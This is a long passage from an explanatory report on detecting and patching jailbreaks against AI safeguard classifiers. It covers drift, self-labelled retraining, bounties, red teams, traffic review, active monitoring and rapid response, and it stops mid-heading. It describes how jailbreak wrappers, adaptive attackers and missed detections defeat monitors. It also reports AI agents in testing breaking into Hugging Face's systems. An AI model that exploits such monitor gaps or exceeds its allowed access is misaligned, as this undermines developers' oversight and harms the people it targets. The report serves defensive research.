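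A longer study, *TESSERACT* (2024), tested two Android malware detectors on data spanning 48 months. Their performance on harmless apps did not obviously decline apart from one bad month, so the decline was mainly in detecting malware. The deep learning detector held up better, especially in the second year. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) reports that detectors built without regard to drift do not cope with it, and that a detector lasts longer if its training accounts for how the data has been changing.

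JailbreaksOverTime shows the same pattern, with a detector that gets worse at catching harmful inputs over time. It also tests the detector only on data from after the training period. A developer who shuffled all ten months of data, trained on one part and tested on the rest would probably have measured a factor close to the launch figure of 500, because the detector would already have trained on the autumn's jailbreaks.

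### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Retraining the classifier on recent inputs is the obvious remedy, but it requires labels showing which of them are jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues first measured what perfect labels would achieve. Each week they added that week's inputs, all correctly labelled, to the training data and trained a new classifier on all the data so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these weekly classifiers caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole dataset, while a classifier trained only on the first month caught 95.8%. Having people label all of a company's traffic would be too expensive, so the 99.7% is a ceiling on what retraining can achieve in practice.

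Self-labelling is the cheaper method. People label only the first month of inputs. After that, the current classifier labels each week's inputs as jailbreaks or benign queries at the end of the week. The developer adds the labelled inputs to the training data as if the labels were correct, trains a new classifier, and uses it for the next week.

Retraining on self-labelled data matched retraining on perfect labels, with detection rates of 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 99.8% at a rate of 1%. At the 0.1% rate, weekly retraining raised the risk reduction factor from 24 to 333. Across ten repeats of the experiment, results for the retrained classifiers varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about two points for the classifier that stayed fixed.

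Retraining monthly instead of weekly made no difference in this setting. In the last month of data, classifiers that the team retrained monthly on their own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at false-positive rates of both 0.1% and 1%, as did the weekly ones. The fixed classifier caught 94.5% at the 0.1% rate and 97.5% at the 1% rate.

The method works because drift in this dataset is slow, so each week's classifier only has to recognise jailbreaks a little different from last week's. As new jailbreaks appeared, the classifier became less confident about them but usually still scored them high enough to label them correctly. Training on those examples then restored its confidence, which prepared it for the next variants.

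The way the team built the dataset may also have helped retraining. Random draws from JailbreakChat's 76 jailbreaks selected 74 of them, which supply 3,000 of the examples, about 40 each. Once a classifier has trained on a jailbreak, most later examples of that jailbreak differ only in the harmful request. A classifier would learn less from retraining if attackers rewrote their jailbreaks for every use.

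### When maintenance makes a classifier worse

Piet and colleagues then started with only one week of correct labels instead of a month. They retrained the classifier weekly, monthly or bimonthly (every two months), using either correct labels or its own predictions as labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each version caught.

| False-positive rate | Labels | Weekly | Monthly | Bimonthly |
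|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never retrained | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% | Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1% | Self-labels | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.3% | Never retrained | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.3% | Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | Self-labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, retraining the classifier on self-labels worked worse than leaving it alone, and longer retraining intervals made the results worse. Bimonthly retraining produced a miss rate of 3.7%, compared with 2.0% without retraining, which cut the risk reduction factor from 50 to 27.

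Training each classifier on its predecessor's labels creates a feedback loop that reinforces errors. When a classifier labels a jailbreak as benign, the next one trains on that label and becomes more likely to miss similar jailbreaks. When a classifier labels benign queries as jailbreaks, the next one gives similar queries higher scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, which lets more jailbreaks through.

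A classifier trained on only one week of data makes more of these errors at the start. A longer retraining interval adds to them because the inputs have drifted further by the time the classifier labels them. Correct labels keep the classifier from retraining on its own mistakes, so the interval hardly matters in the rows that use them.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels is like calibrating a gauge against its own reading. The records would show maintenance on the right dates even if the retraining had not corrected the classifier's errors, as at Buncefield, where each test of the switch left it disabled.

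The evidence that self-labelled retraining does outright harm is weaker than the table suggests, because the team ran each comparison only once. In the main experiment, which they ran ten times, the fixed classifier's result varied by about two percentage points, more than the largest gap between it and the self-labelled versions (1.7 points). The evidence that the self-labelled versions do worse than those trained on correct labels, by 2.3 to 3.4 points at a false-positive rate of 1%, is stronger.

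At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling was better than no retraining, and the longer intervals made almost no difference. But the classifier that started from one week of data and retrained on its own labels could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which may be the more serious failure for a company that cannot accept more false alarms than that.

Attempts to save money on training caused similar trouble, even with a full month of correct labels at the start. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier that retrained weekly on all its self-labelled data caught 99.8% of jailbreaks. Retraining on only the half of the data it was least certain about lowered this to 97.8%, and using only the most uncertain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. The classifier that never retrained did better than both, catching 98.0%. Uncertain examples are the most likely to show drift, but the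 classifier is also most likely to mislabel them.

Another way to reduce the compute needed for retraining is to freeze the language model and retrain only a small layer on top of it. At the same 1% rate, this version caught 96.4% with no retraining, 95.6% with self-labels and 99.9% with correct labels. A model a third of the size, with all its weights retrained, gained about one percentage point from self-labels and six from correct labels.

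The standard calculation for a valve assumes that each test and repair returns the PFD to zero. For a classifier retrained on its own labels, a developer would have to check that assumption after every update. The developer cannot use the classifier's own labels for this, because they repeat its mistakes, but could use a human-labelled sample that includes recent inputs. The developer could run the old and new versions on that sample and keep the old one if the new one does worse.

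Self-labelling fails badly when the change is sudden. Piet and colleagues tested their continuously retrained classifier on two types of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. They give no false-positive rate for this test. Another round of self-labelled retraining would have labelled most of the missed prompts as benign. Another method in the same paper, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also works with other harmful requests, caught considerably more.

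### Attackers who look for the gaps

All this evidence comes from jailbreaks that people posted publicly in 2023. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn conversations, single-purpose jailbreaks and, except in that last test, software-generated jailbreaks. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The drift they measured therefore came from people adapting to the chatbots' own refusals. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months (at a false-positive rate of 0.1%) is probably optimistic for a classifier that attackers probe directly.

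The dataset also omits the period when each jailbreak was new. The team treated the day a JailbreakChat entry had the most votes as the day it appeared and discarded the earlier votes, but some people were already using the jailbreak before then, when it was less widely known.

More recent tests measure how long a skilled attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and the forbidden information they extract is about as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would give. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long.

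The 10-minute figure is the time the expert took to find and apply a weakness that was already public, so it shows how little effort a jailbreak takes once it has spread. The 7 hours went into developing a new universal jailbreak, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer. If somebody published that jailbreak, though, the second system would be about as easy to break as the first until its developer fixed it.

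The 7 hours also come from one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's work, reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, against 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found very little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. A developer who credits a classifier with a risk reduction factor therefore needs evidence for each category of harm, and results for biology would not support the same credit for cybersecurity.

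The 2026 figures on jailbreak discovery are no more reassuring than the earlier ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak from the search, compared with 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in the first round of testing and on none after OpenAI added further defences.

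The UK AI Security Institute tested the same system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each report. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and some of them supported long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but the institute expects more testing would find similar ones. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifier's verdicts as they worked. Ordinary attackers lack this access and would presumably need longer.

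*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an estimate closer to what an outside attacker would face. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result for GPT-5.6 does not necessarily contradict the institute's, since FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks after OpenAI had patched the vulnerabilities the institute had reported.

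Hours and dollars measure the effort needed for one discovery, not a failure rate. The time until the next discovery also depends on how many people are trying. If ten experts each spend a working day on a system that takes one expert 7 hours to break, its developer should expect somebody to succeed that day, whatever the retraining schedule.

Weekly retraining suits slow drift, but when a jailbreak appears at a random time, the next update is three and a half days away on average. That update helps only if the training data includes the jailbreak with the right label. If the classifier missed the jailbreak, the classifier's own label will be wrong, so a person or another system has to notice it first.

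## Finding the jailbreaks a classifier misses

A misuse classifier has to block every jailbreak, including those nobody has devised yet, so no test can check it as completely as closing a valve checks the valve. Developers therefore combine partial checks. They rerun old jailbreaks, ask experts to look for new ones, pay outsiders who find them, review live traffic after the model has answered, and watch the websites where people share jailbreaks.

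### Rerunning known jailbreaks

Rerunning known jailbreaks is the check most like a proof test. The developer keeps every jailbreak it has fixed and tries them all again whenever it changes the classifier, the guarded model or the product, which software engineers call regression testing. These tests can run automatically, so a developer could also run them every night.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the reruns before Astra's release showed no material regressions. None of the previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that a model must turn into working attacks. Systematic variations on those jailbreaks also failed. OpenAI then searched for new techniques, found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and added defences against them.

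The safeguards blocked every old jailbreak, but new ones still worked. Rerunning the old jailbreaks shows only that past repairs still hold, and doing it more often does not test for new jailbreaks. Similarly, moving a valve partway every hour would not show whether it closes fully.

A fixed list of jailbreaks also favours newer models. OpenAI tests its models, without their classifiers, on jailbreaks that attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score lower. To see whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker program that supplied none of the training data.

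### Red teams

A red team is a group that attacks a developer's safeguards at the developer's request. The work usually begins because a release is planned and may last days or weeks, and some developers continue it after the release. Red teams can find new jailbreaks and show how much harmful help each one gives. They cannot find jailbreaks they do not think of or have time to try, and their results apply only to the version of the safeguards they attacked.

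One measured part of OpenAI's automated search on Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 700,000 GPU-hours reported for GPT-5.6, because it covers only part of the effort and OpenAI says its newer attack programs achieve more with the same computing. Much of the internal testing used information that customers never see, including the model's reasoning and OpenAI's detailed safeguard policies.

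Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra through an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that got help OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well.

The four companies' clean results are less reassuring than four clean inspections of a valve would be, because OpenAI's own search had found working jailbreaks on the same model. OpenAI's testers had more access, and OpenAI may have blocked those jailbreaks before the companies tried. Either way, a clean result depends heavily on who tested, when, and how much access they had.

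### Bounties

Bounties attract people whom the developer would not have thought to hire. The developer sets the questions and the reward, and researchers choose when to search. OpenAI used to run bounties as separate campaigns, with gaps between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaigns into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

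Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also takes reports continuously. It pays accepted researchers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's classifiers on a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers get free access to a copy that matches the latest model and classifiers in service, so a successful attack reveals a fault in the live system. Anthropic has also offered bounties on classifiers that it had not yet deployed.

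These programmes concentrate on biology, so they reveal little about other kinds of misuse, although Anthropic ran a separate bounty on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and doesn't pay for problems that are easy to find or already widely known.

A bounty won't reveal a jailbreak if its finder prefers to keep or sell it. The reward may also be too small to attract a serious search. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, so a researcher could spend the equivalent of a large part of the $50,000 reward and still find nothing. By comparison, OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional software vulnerability (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with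 bonuses*).

A bounty that nobody wins, which developers sometimes cite as evidence of a strong classifier, puts only a rough upper limit on how often people find jailbreaks. In an early private bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, almost 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and VentureBeat reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. If people found one every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The result therefore makes rates much above one per 1,000 hours unlikely, but it cannot exclude lower ones, which could still matter because the users of a popular AI system could together spend 1,000 hours searching in a few days.

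HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in February 2025, in which Anthropic put a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the classifiers and invited anyone to try to get past them. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne puts their combined reward at $55,000. The classifier had changed since the earlier exercise, so we can't tell whether opening the challenge to more people caused the different outcome.

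### Reviewing live traffic

Red teams and bounty hunters find possible jailbreaks, but a review of live traffic finds the ones people are using. It can also catch people who would never report a jailbreak for a reward. The review continues for as long as the product is in use, and each model response can trigger a check.

Developers often check a response for harm only after the user has received it. The approach in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a developer can recognise harmful responses only after sending them. Thorough review may be too expensive or too slow to run while the model is writing, especially if a person does it.

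Anthropic's self-assessment check, in which the model rates its own finished conversations, is a review of this kind. OpenAI also reviews accounts, and when one passes a set risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. This helps with users who split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, although a user who spreads the steps over several accounts is harder to follow. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person. OpenAI also includes conversations from its investigations team in the set it uses to evaluate its misuse monitors, which can improve later tests.

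Traffic review cannot find a jailbreak before its first use, and it misses harmful responses that look harmless to the reviewer. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, which presumably leaves little to review later. An automated reviewer can miss the same jailbreaks as the classifier if both were trained on the same examples.

### Testing what a suspicious prompt can unlock

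Piet and colleagues designed a review method called active monitoring to avoid that shared blind spot. It tests what a jailbreak does instead of relying on what it looks like, the way a classifier does. Any universal jailbreak should work with other harmful requests, even if its wording is unfamiliar, so the developer can test a suspected one with some of those requests.

The system first runs a harm detector on the model's response and drops the conversation if the response seems harmless. Many companies already run such detectors, and dropping these conversations avoids the expensive steps that follow. A language model then separates the prompt into the harmful request and the wrapper, the text around the request that got it past the safeguards. In the experiment, it did this correctly 95% of the time.

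Finally, the system puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, one at a time, and sends each to a small language model. Each request is for a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The harm detector checks the ten responses, and the system counts how many types of harm appear. If at least five appear, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm rather than harmful responses avoids the common mistake of treating a prompt that works for only one purpose as a general jailbreak. Given such a prompt, the model may ignore each new request and answer the original one. That produces up to ten harmful responses, but all of the same type, so the score is one. If the wrapper has no effect, the model refuses and the score stays near zero.

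On the JailbreaksOverTime data, active monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. Both figures are below the 99.8% that the detector retrained weekly on its own labels reached at the same false-positive rate. But active monitoring did much better on AutoDAN and GCG, the two machine-generated families that were absent from the training data:

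| Family | Prompts | Share that drew a harmful response | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The last two columns include only the prompts that drew a harmful response. The sample is smaller than it looks, because Piet and colleagues made the prompts by combining the same 50 requests with 32 AutoDAN wrappers and 24 GCG wrappers. The advantage over the retrained detector is still large. Piet and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the separation step, which sometimes failed to isolate the wrapper.

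Active monitoring did not drift over the ten months of data. About 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those.

### What active monitoring can miss

The method depends on the harm detector. If the detector classifies a harmful response as harmless, the system never examines the prompt. Piet and colleagues compared several detectors and chose OpenAI's moderation tool as the most accurate, but general-purpose tools may well miss the technical detail that makes an answer about biology or hacking dangerous. A developer worried about weapons would need a detector that recognises such detail, and that detector would also miss some harmful responses.

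The threshold of five types of harm would also miss a jailbreak that works on every biological question but on nothing else. Anthropic's researchers would call this jailbreak universal, yet it would score at most one. A developer could catch it by drawing all ten test requests from biology, but would then need another way to tell whether the model had answered the new request or repeated its answer to the original.

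Piet and colleagues argue that missing a jailbreak's first use matters less if the jailbreak spreads, because each later use is another chance to detect it. If each use of an AutoDAN jailbreak had an independent 51% chance of detection, the chance of catching it at least once in five uses would be 97%. Detections are probably not independent, though, because a wrapper that defeats the separation step once is likely to defeat it again. An attacker who needs only one answer may also never reuse the jailbreak.

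The false-positive rate is another problem. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a successful jailbreak, a million conversations would contain 100. Active monitoring would catch at most 96 of them and would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be real. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest that the method may be better for helping human analysts find new threats than for automatic retraining. Analysts could group the flags by wrapper, since a jailbreak that is spreading should turn up repeatedly.

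### Watching where people share jailbreaks

A post on a public site can also alert the developer to a jailbreak. A program could check the main forums and prompt-sharing sites every hour, and votes like those on JailbreakChat would show which jailbreaks are gaining users.

A posted jailbreak is easier to test than one that has to be found in traffic, because people often share the wrapper without a request. The developer can then skip the first two steps of active monitoring and try the wrapper on its own guarded model. Most posts will not be useful, as Piet and colleagues found with the JailbreakHub prompts.

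Monitoring public sites will miss jailbreaks that people keep private or trade in closed groups, and by the time someone posts a jailbreak, others may already have used it. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke even one of the best defences of its time within hours of its release.

Anthropic wants its bounty programme to be the single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, though the large rewards are for new ones. Jailbreaking contests attract some of the same people as the programme. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

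### Estimating coverage without a list of faults

Active monitoring's detection rates of 51% and 79% resemble proof-test coverage. Using HSE's failure rates, the partial valve test described earlier has a coverage of 56%, while a full test typically aims for more than 95%. By comparison, active monitoring would be a fair partial test, and the retrained detector, with rates of 10% and 14%, would be a very poor one.

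The figures measure different things, however. The 56% comes from a list of the ways the valve can fail, with a rate for each. The list is short because the valve has few parts, and thousands of similar valves have failed in the same ways. Analysts may disagree about the percentages, but they can work from the same list.

Nobody can write such a list for undiscovered jailbreaks. A prompt can be almost any text, and a jailbreak has no field record until somebody finds it. After the developer fixes it, attackers look for different ones, so past jailbreaks are a biased sample of future ones. The 51% and 79% are for two families that researchers already knew and kept out of training. They would be proof-test coverage only if future jailbreaks resembled those two.

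Developers can still keep known jailbreak families out of training, as Piet and colleagues did, to test whether a method copes with one kind of novelty.

Another approach would borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two red teams search independently, and one finds 20 jailbreaks and the other 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks, so its 15 are perhaps a quarter of all the jailbreaks, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams found 30, which is 50% coverage. Both teams will tend to find the easy jailbreaks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the true coverage is probably lower than 50%. The teams would also have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

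Bounties offer a more direct measurement. One stated aim of Anthropic's programme is to test whether its monitoring systems can detect vulnerabilities. Each successful attack by a participant is a known fault in traffic that Anthropic could monitor. Coverage would be the share of these attacks that the monitors flag before the participant reports them, and detection time would be the delay before each flag. This could overestimate coverage of real misuse, because bounty hunters have little reason to hide from the monitors.

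### What developers disclose about detection time

Anthropic publishes neither number in its description of the programme. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's bio bounty has a similar agreement. This secrecy slows the spread of jailbreaks, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how long each one worked.

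OpenAI says a rapid-response programme investigates new findings around the clock. In the Astra system card, it adds that it tracks outside testers' findings and whether it has fixed them. Neither document gives the typical time between a jailbreak's first use and its detection.

A detection time has been reported for a different kind of failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened and has since added more monitoring of its agents. The incident shows that a leading developer can take days to notice a serious failure in its own systems. The week is not an estimate for misuse by customers, because nobody used a jailbreak and the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests.

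Once developers know what a jailbreak looks like, they could work out how long it took to detect by searching stored traffic for its earliest use and comparing that date with the date of the first alert. This would give only a minimum detection time, because the search would miss any earlier uses in traffic that had already been deleted.

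## Retraining a classifier from a few observed jailbreaks

A developer who finds a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it. A classifier trained repeatedly on the same prompt tends to learn that prompt rather than the technique, so an altered version can still get through. Rapid response addresses this by using a language model to write many more examples.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea in 2024, and Anthropic has since made it part of its defences. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to improve its systems rapidly in response. Its report on the safeguards lists "a range of rapid response options" with different trade-offs but gives little detail about them. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the safeguards use the framework that Peng and colleagues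 proposed.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The developer gives a language model a prompt that has already obtained a harmful response, and asks it to summarize the strategy and then write a new prompt that uses the same strategy to request something else harmful. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. They asked for 1,000 variants of each strategy and spread them over many harmful requests, so that the classifier could not simply learn the topic of the original prompt.

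The variants and the observed jailbreaks formed the harmful half of the training set, about 6,000 prompts. The other half was ordinary queries from WildChat. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 2, an input classifier, with one pass through this data.

Finally, they reset the blocking threshold so that the system refused the same share of queries as before. Without this step, a retrained classifier could catch more jailbreaks merely because it blocked more queries overall.

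Some variants were poor. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb, but it asked for a household device that gives a community an emergency warning. Six strategies with 1,000 variants each come to 6,000, so the team seems to have kept nearly all of them, including harmless prompts labeled harmful. Enough mislabeled prompts could teach a classifier to block legitimate requests.

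The team compared fine-tuning with four other ways of using the variants:

- For the regex method, a language model writes text patterns that match the jailbreaks, and revises any pattern that also matches harmless queries. The system blocks whatever matches a pattern.
- The embedding method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and fits a simple statistical classifier to those numbers.
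- The few-shot method leaves the classifier's weights alone. For each incoming prompt, it shows the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks or variants as examples.
- The defence-prompt method does not block anything. A language model writes a short reminder about safety, which the system adds to the user's message so that the guarded model itself will refuse.

### Results on RapidResponseBench

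To compare the methods, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published jailbreak strategies. The guarded models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The team left out one strategy for GPT-4o because it never worked on that model.

Each jailbreak strategy had three sets of attacks, based on separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The observed jailbreaks came from the first set. The second set tested whether the updated system stopped the same strategy when it was used with other requests. The third used altered versions of the strategy that the classifier had not seen, to imitate attackers who adjust a jailbreak after a fix.

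After one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. These reductions are relative to the success rate before the update, so they do not give a PFD directly.

A second experiment measured the absolute success rate of the two kinds of attack combined. It was 12% when the harmful half of the training data was just the observed jailbreaks repeated many times, and about 1.3% with 1,000 generated variants per strategy. If each attack counts as a demand, proliferation raised the risk reduction factor from about 8 to about 77.

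The combined figure doesn't show how much better the update worked on attacks with seen strategies than on the variants. If both kinds of attack succeeded equally often before the update, the two experiments together imply that about 0.15% of attacks with seen strategies and 2.4% of the variants got through afterwards, which are reductions by factors of about 650 and 40. The lower factor is safer to use because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working can alter it.

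The average over strategies also hides differences between them. An average of 1.3% could mean that five of the six strategies failed completely and the sixth, which attackers would soon settle on, succeeded on nearly 8% of attempts.

Regex was the second-best method on seen strategies, where it cut attack success more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did much worse on the variants. The embedding method also did worse on the variants, while the few-shot method declined less. Without any proliferation, the defence prompt worked better than fine-tuning or regex, but it hardly improved with more variants.

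Fine-tuning gained most from extra variants, and it also gained from a better model to write them. The remaining attack success fell by about 40% between the weakest and strongest of these models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, though it did not fall at every step.

### The cost to harmless queries

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless WildChat queries, though fine-tuning caused only a minimal increase. Peng and colleagues caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, so fine-tuning may have kept refusals low partly by teaching the classifier what WildChat queries look like. They also used a version of WildChat filtered to remove inappropriate content, which probably contained few of the alarming but legitimate questions that a toxicologist or security engineer might ask.

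Huang and colleagues reran the method with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 4, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write them. With clean training data, the updated classifier wrongly blocked 0.8% to 3.2% of the harmless queries in each of four collections. Even the lowest figure exceeds the refusal rate that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier system. Huang and colleagues were studying attacks on the method rather than trying to minimise refusals, so a developer could probably do better, but would need to measure the refusal rate on queries from outside the training source.

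### Attackers who respond to the update

RapidResponseBench tests retraining under favourable conditions. The jailbreak strategies were already public, and Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the classifier generalises to variants of a known jailbreak. It is not evidence about an unrelated jailbreak, for which the developer would have to start again.

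The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is noticing jailbreaks. A classifier can't be retrained on a jailbreak that nobody notices, but Peng and colleagues assumed that jailbreaks would be detected later, and used a language model to judge which responses were harmful.

The third favourable condition is that nobody attacked the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that adversaries who know how the rapid response system works may be able to design attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

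Tests on guarded models show more clearly how much this matters. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares a fixed set of jailbreaks with an adaptive attacker, a program that learns by trial and error against one particular model. The defence tested is extra training for the model itself, with no separate classifier. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

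| Model | Undefended, fixed attacks | Undefended, adaptive attacker | Defended, fixed attacks | Defended, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% |

On fixed attacks, the undefended GPT-OSS-20B looks five times as resistant as Qwen3-8B, but an adaptive attacker breaks the two almost equally easily. After the extra training, the adaptive attacker almost always failed against three of the models but succeeded against Gemma three times as often as the fixed attacks had, a difference nobody could have predicted from the fixed tests alone.

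Classifiers are probably also vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which attackers who knew the defence got past most existing guardrails. Huang and colleagues cite the same work for attack success rates above 90% against defences whose designers had reported near-complete robustness.

### When a quick repair is enough

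Peng and colleagues name four conditions that determine whether rapid response can limit misuse in practice.

The developer has to identify a jailbreak before malicious users can exploit it. Bounties, responsible disclosure and monitoring help, particularly if most people who find jailbreaks are benevolent and use techniques similar to those of malicious users. If the two groups use different techniques, the developer will mostly learn about jailbreaks that matter less.

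The developer also has to respond in time, which requires clear procedures and a quick, largely automatic way to train, test and release an update. The six strategies in the benchmark were easy to defend against, but Peng and colleagues caution that future ones may not be.

Rapid response works only if each failure is fairly low-stakes, because a repair comes too late if a single response could directly cause great harm. It suits cases where misuse requires a long series of exchanges with a jailbroken model, or where attackers first try their jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model repeat a swear word, because the developer then has a chance to intervene. Developers have little control over whether this condition holds, since it depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

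Lastly, the method has to generalise to the changes that real attackers make. The benchmark's results favour fine-tuning with a large budget for generating variants for this purpose.

### Rapid response in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of rapid response in production. It describes an automated retraining system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for screening chatbot traffic. Several authors work at Sangfor, so the results come from the vendor.

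A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples, which takes five hours. Automatic checks on format, labels and coverage take another three hours. Training takes about six hours and staff work takes two, bringing the total to 16 hours. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report in detail needed an extra stage of training and took 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same work.

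Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The fifteenth was a jailbreak that the three language models imitated poorly. The system failed on it twice, and the staff took over.

These times exclude noticing the threat and collecting examples, as well as the final release review, which Ming and colleagues say is now one of the limits on speed. To find harms that nobody has named yet, the system looks for clusters of unusual conversations and alerts staff only when a cluster contains at least 30. A new kind of misuse could therefore succeed dozens of times before anyone looks at it.

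Sangfor usefully extends the procedure of Peng and colleagues, who used ordinary queries as harmless examples, by also generating harmless requests in the style of each new jailbreak. Before one update, Sangfor's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful inputs that used a particular jailbreak technique, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless inputs in that style because it was reacting to the style. After the update, it caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 1.7%. The catch rate barely changed, so a test that counted only missed jailbreaks would not have revealed the original problem or most of the improvement.

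Sangfor trains mostly on samples that the old classifier got wrong or was unsure about, but it keeps some easy ones. When Ming and colleagues dropped the easy samples in two experiments, the share of harmful inputs the new classifier missed rose from about 1% to 10% in one and from 2% to 11% in the other.

### Retraining a probe

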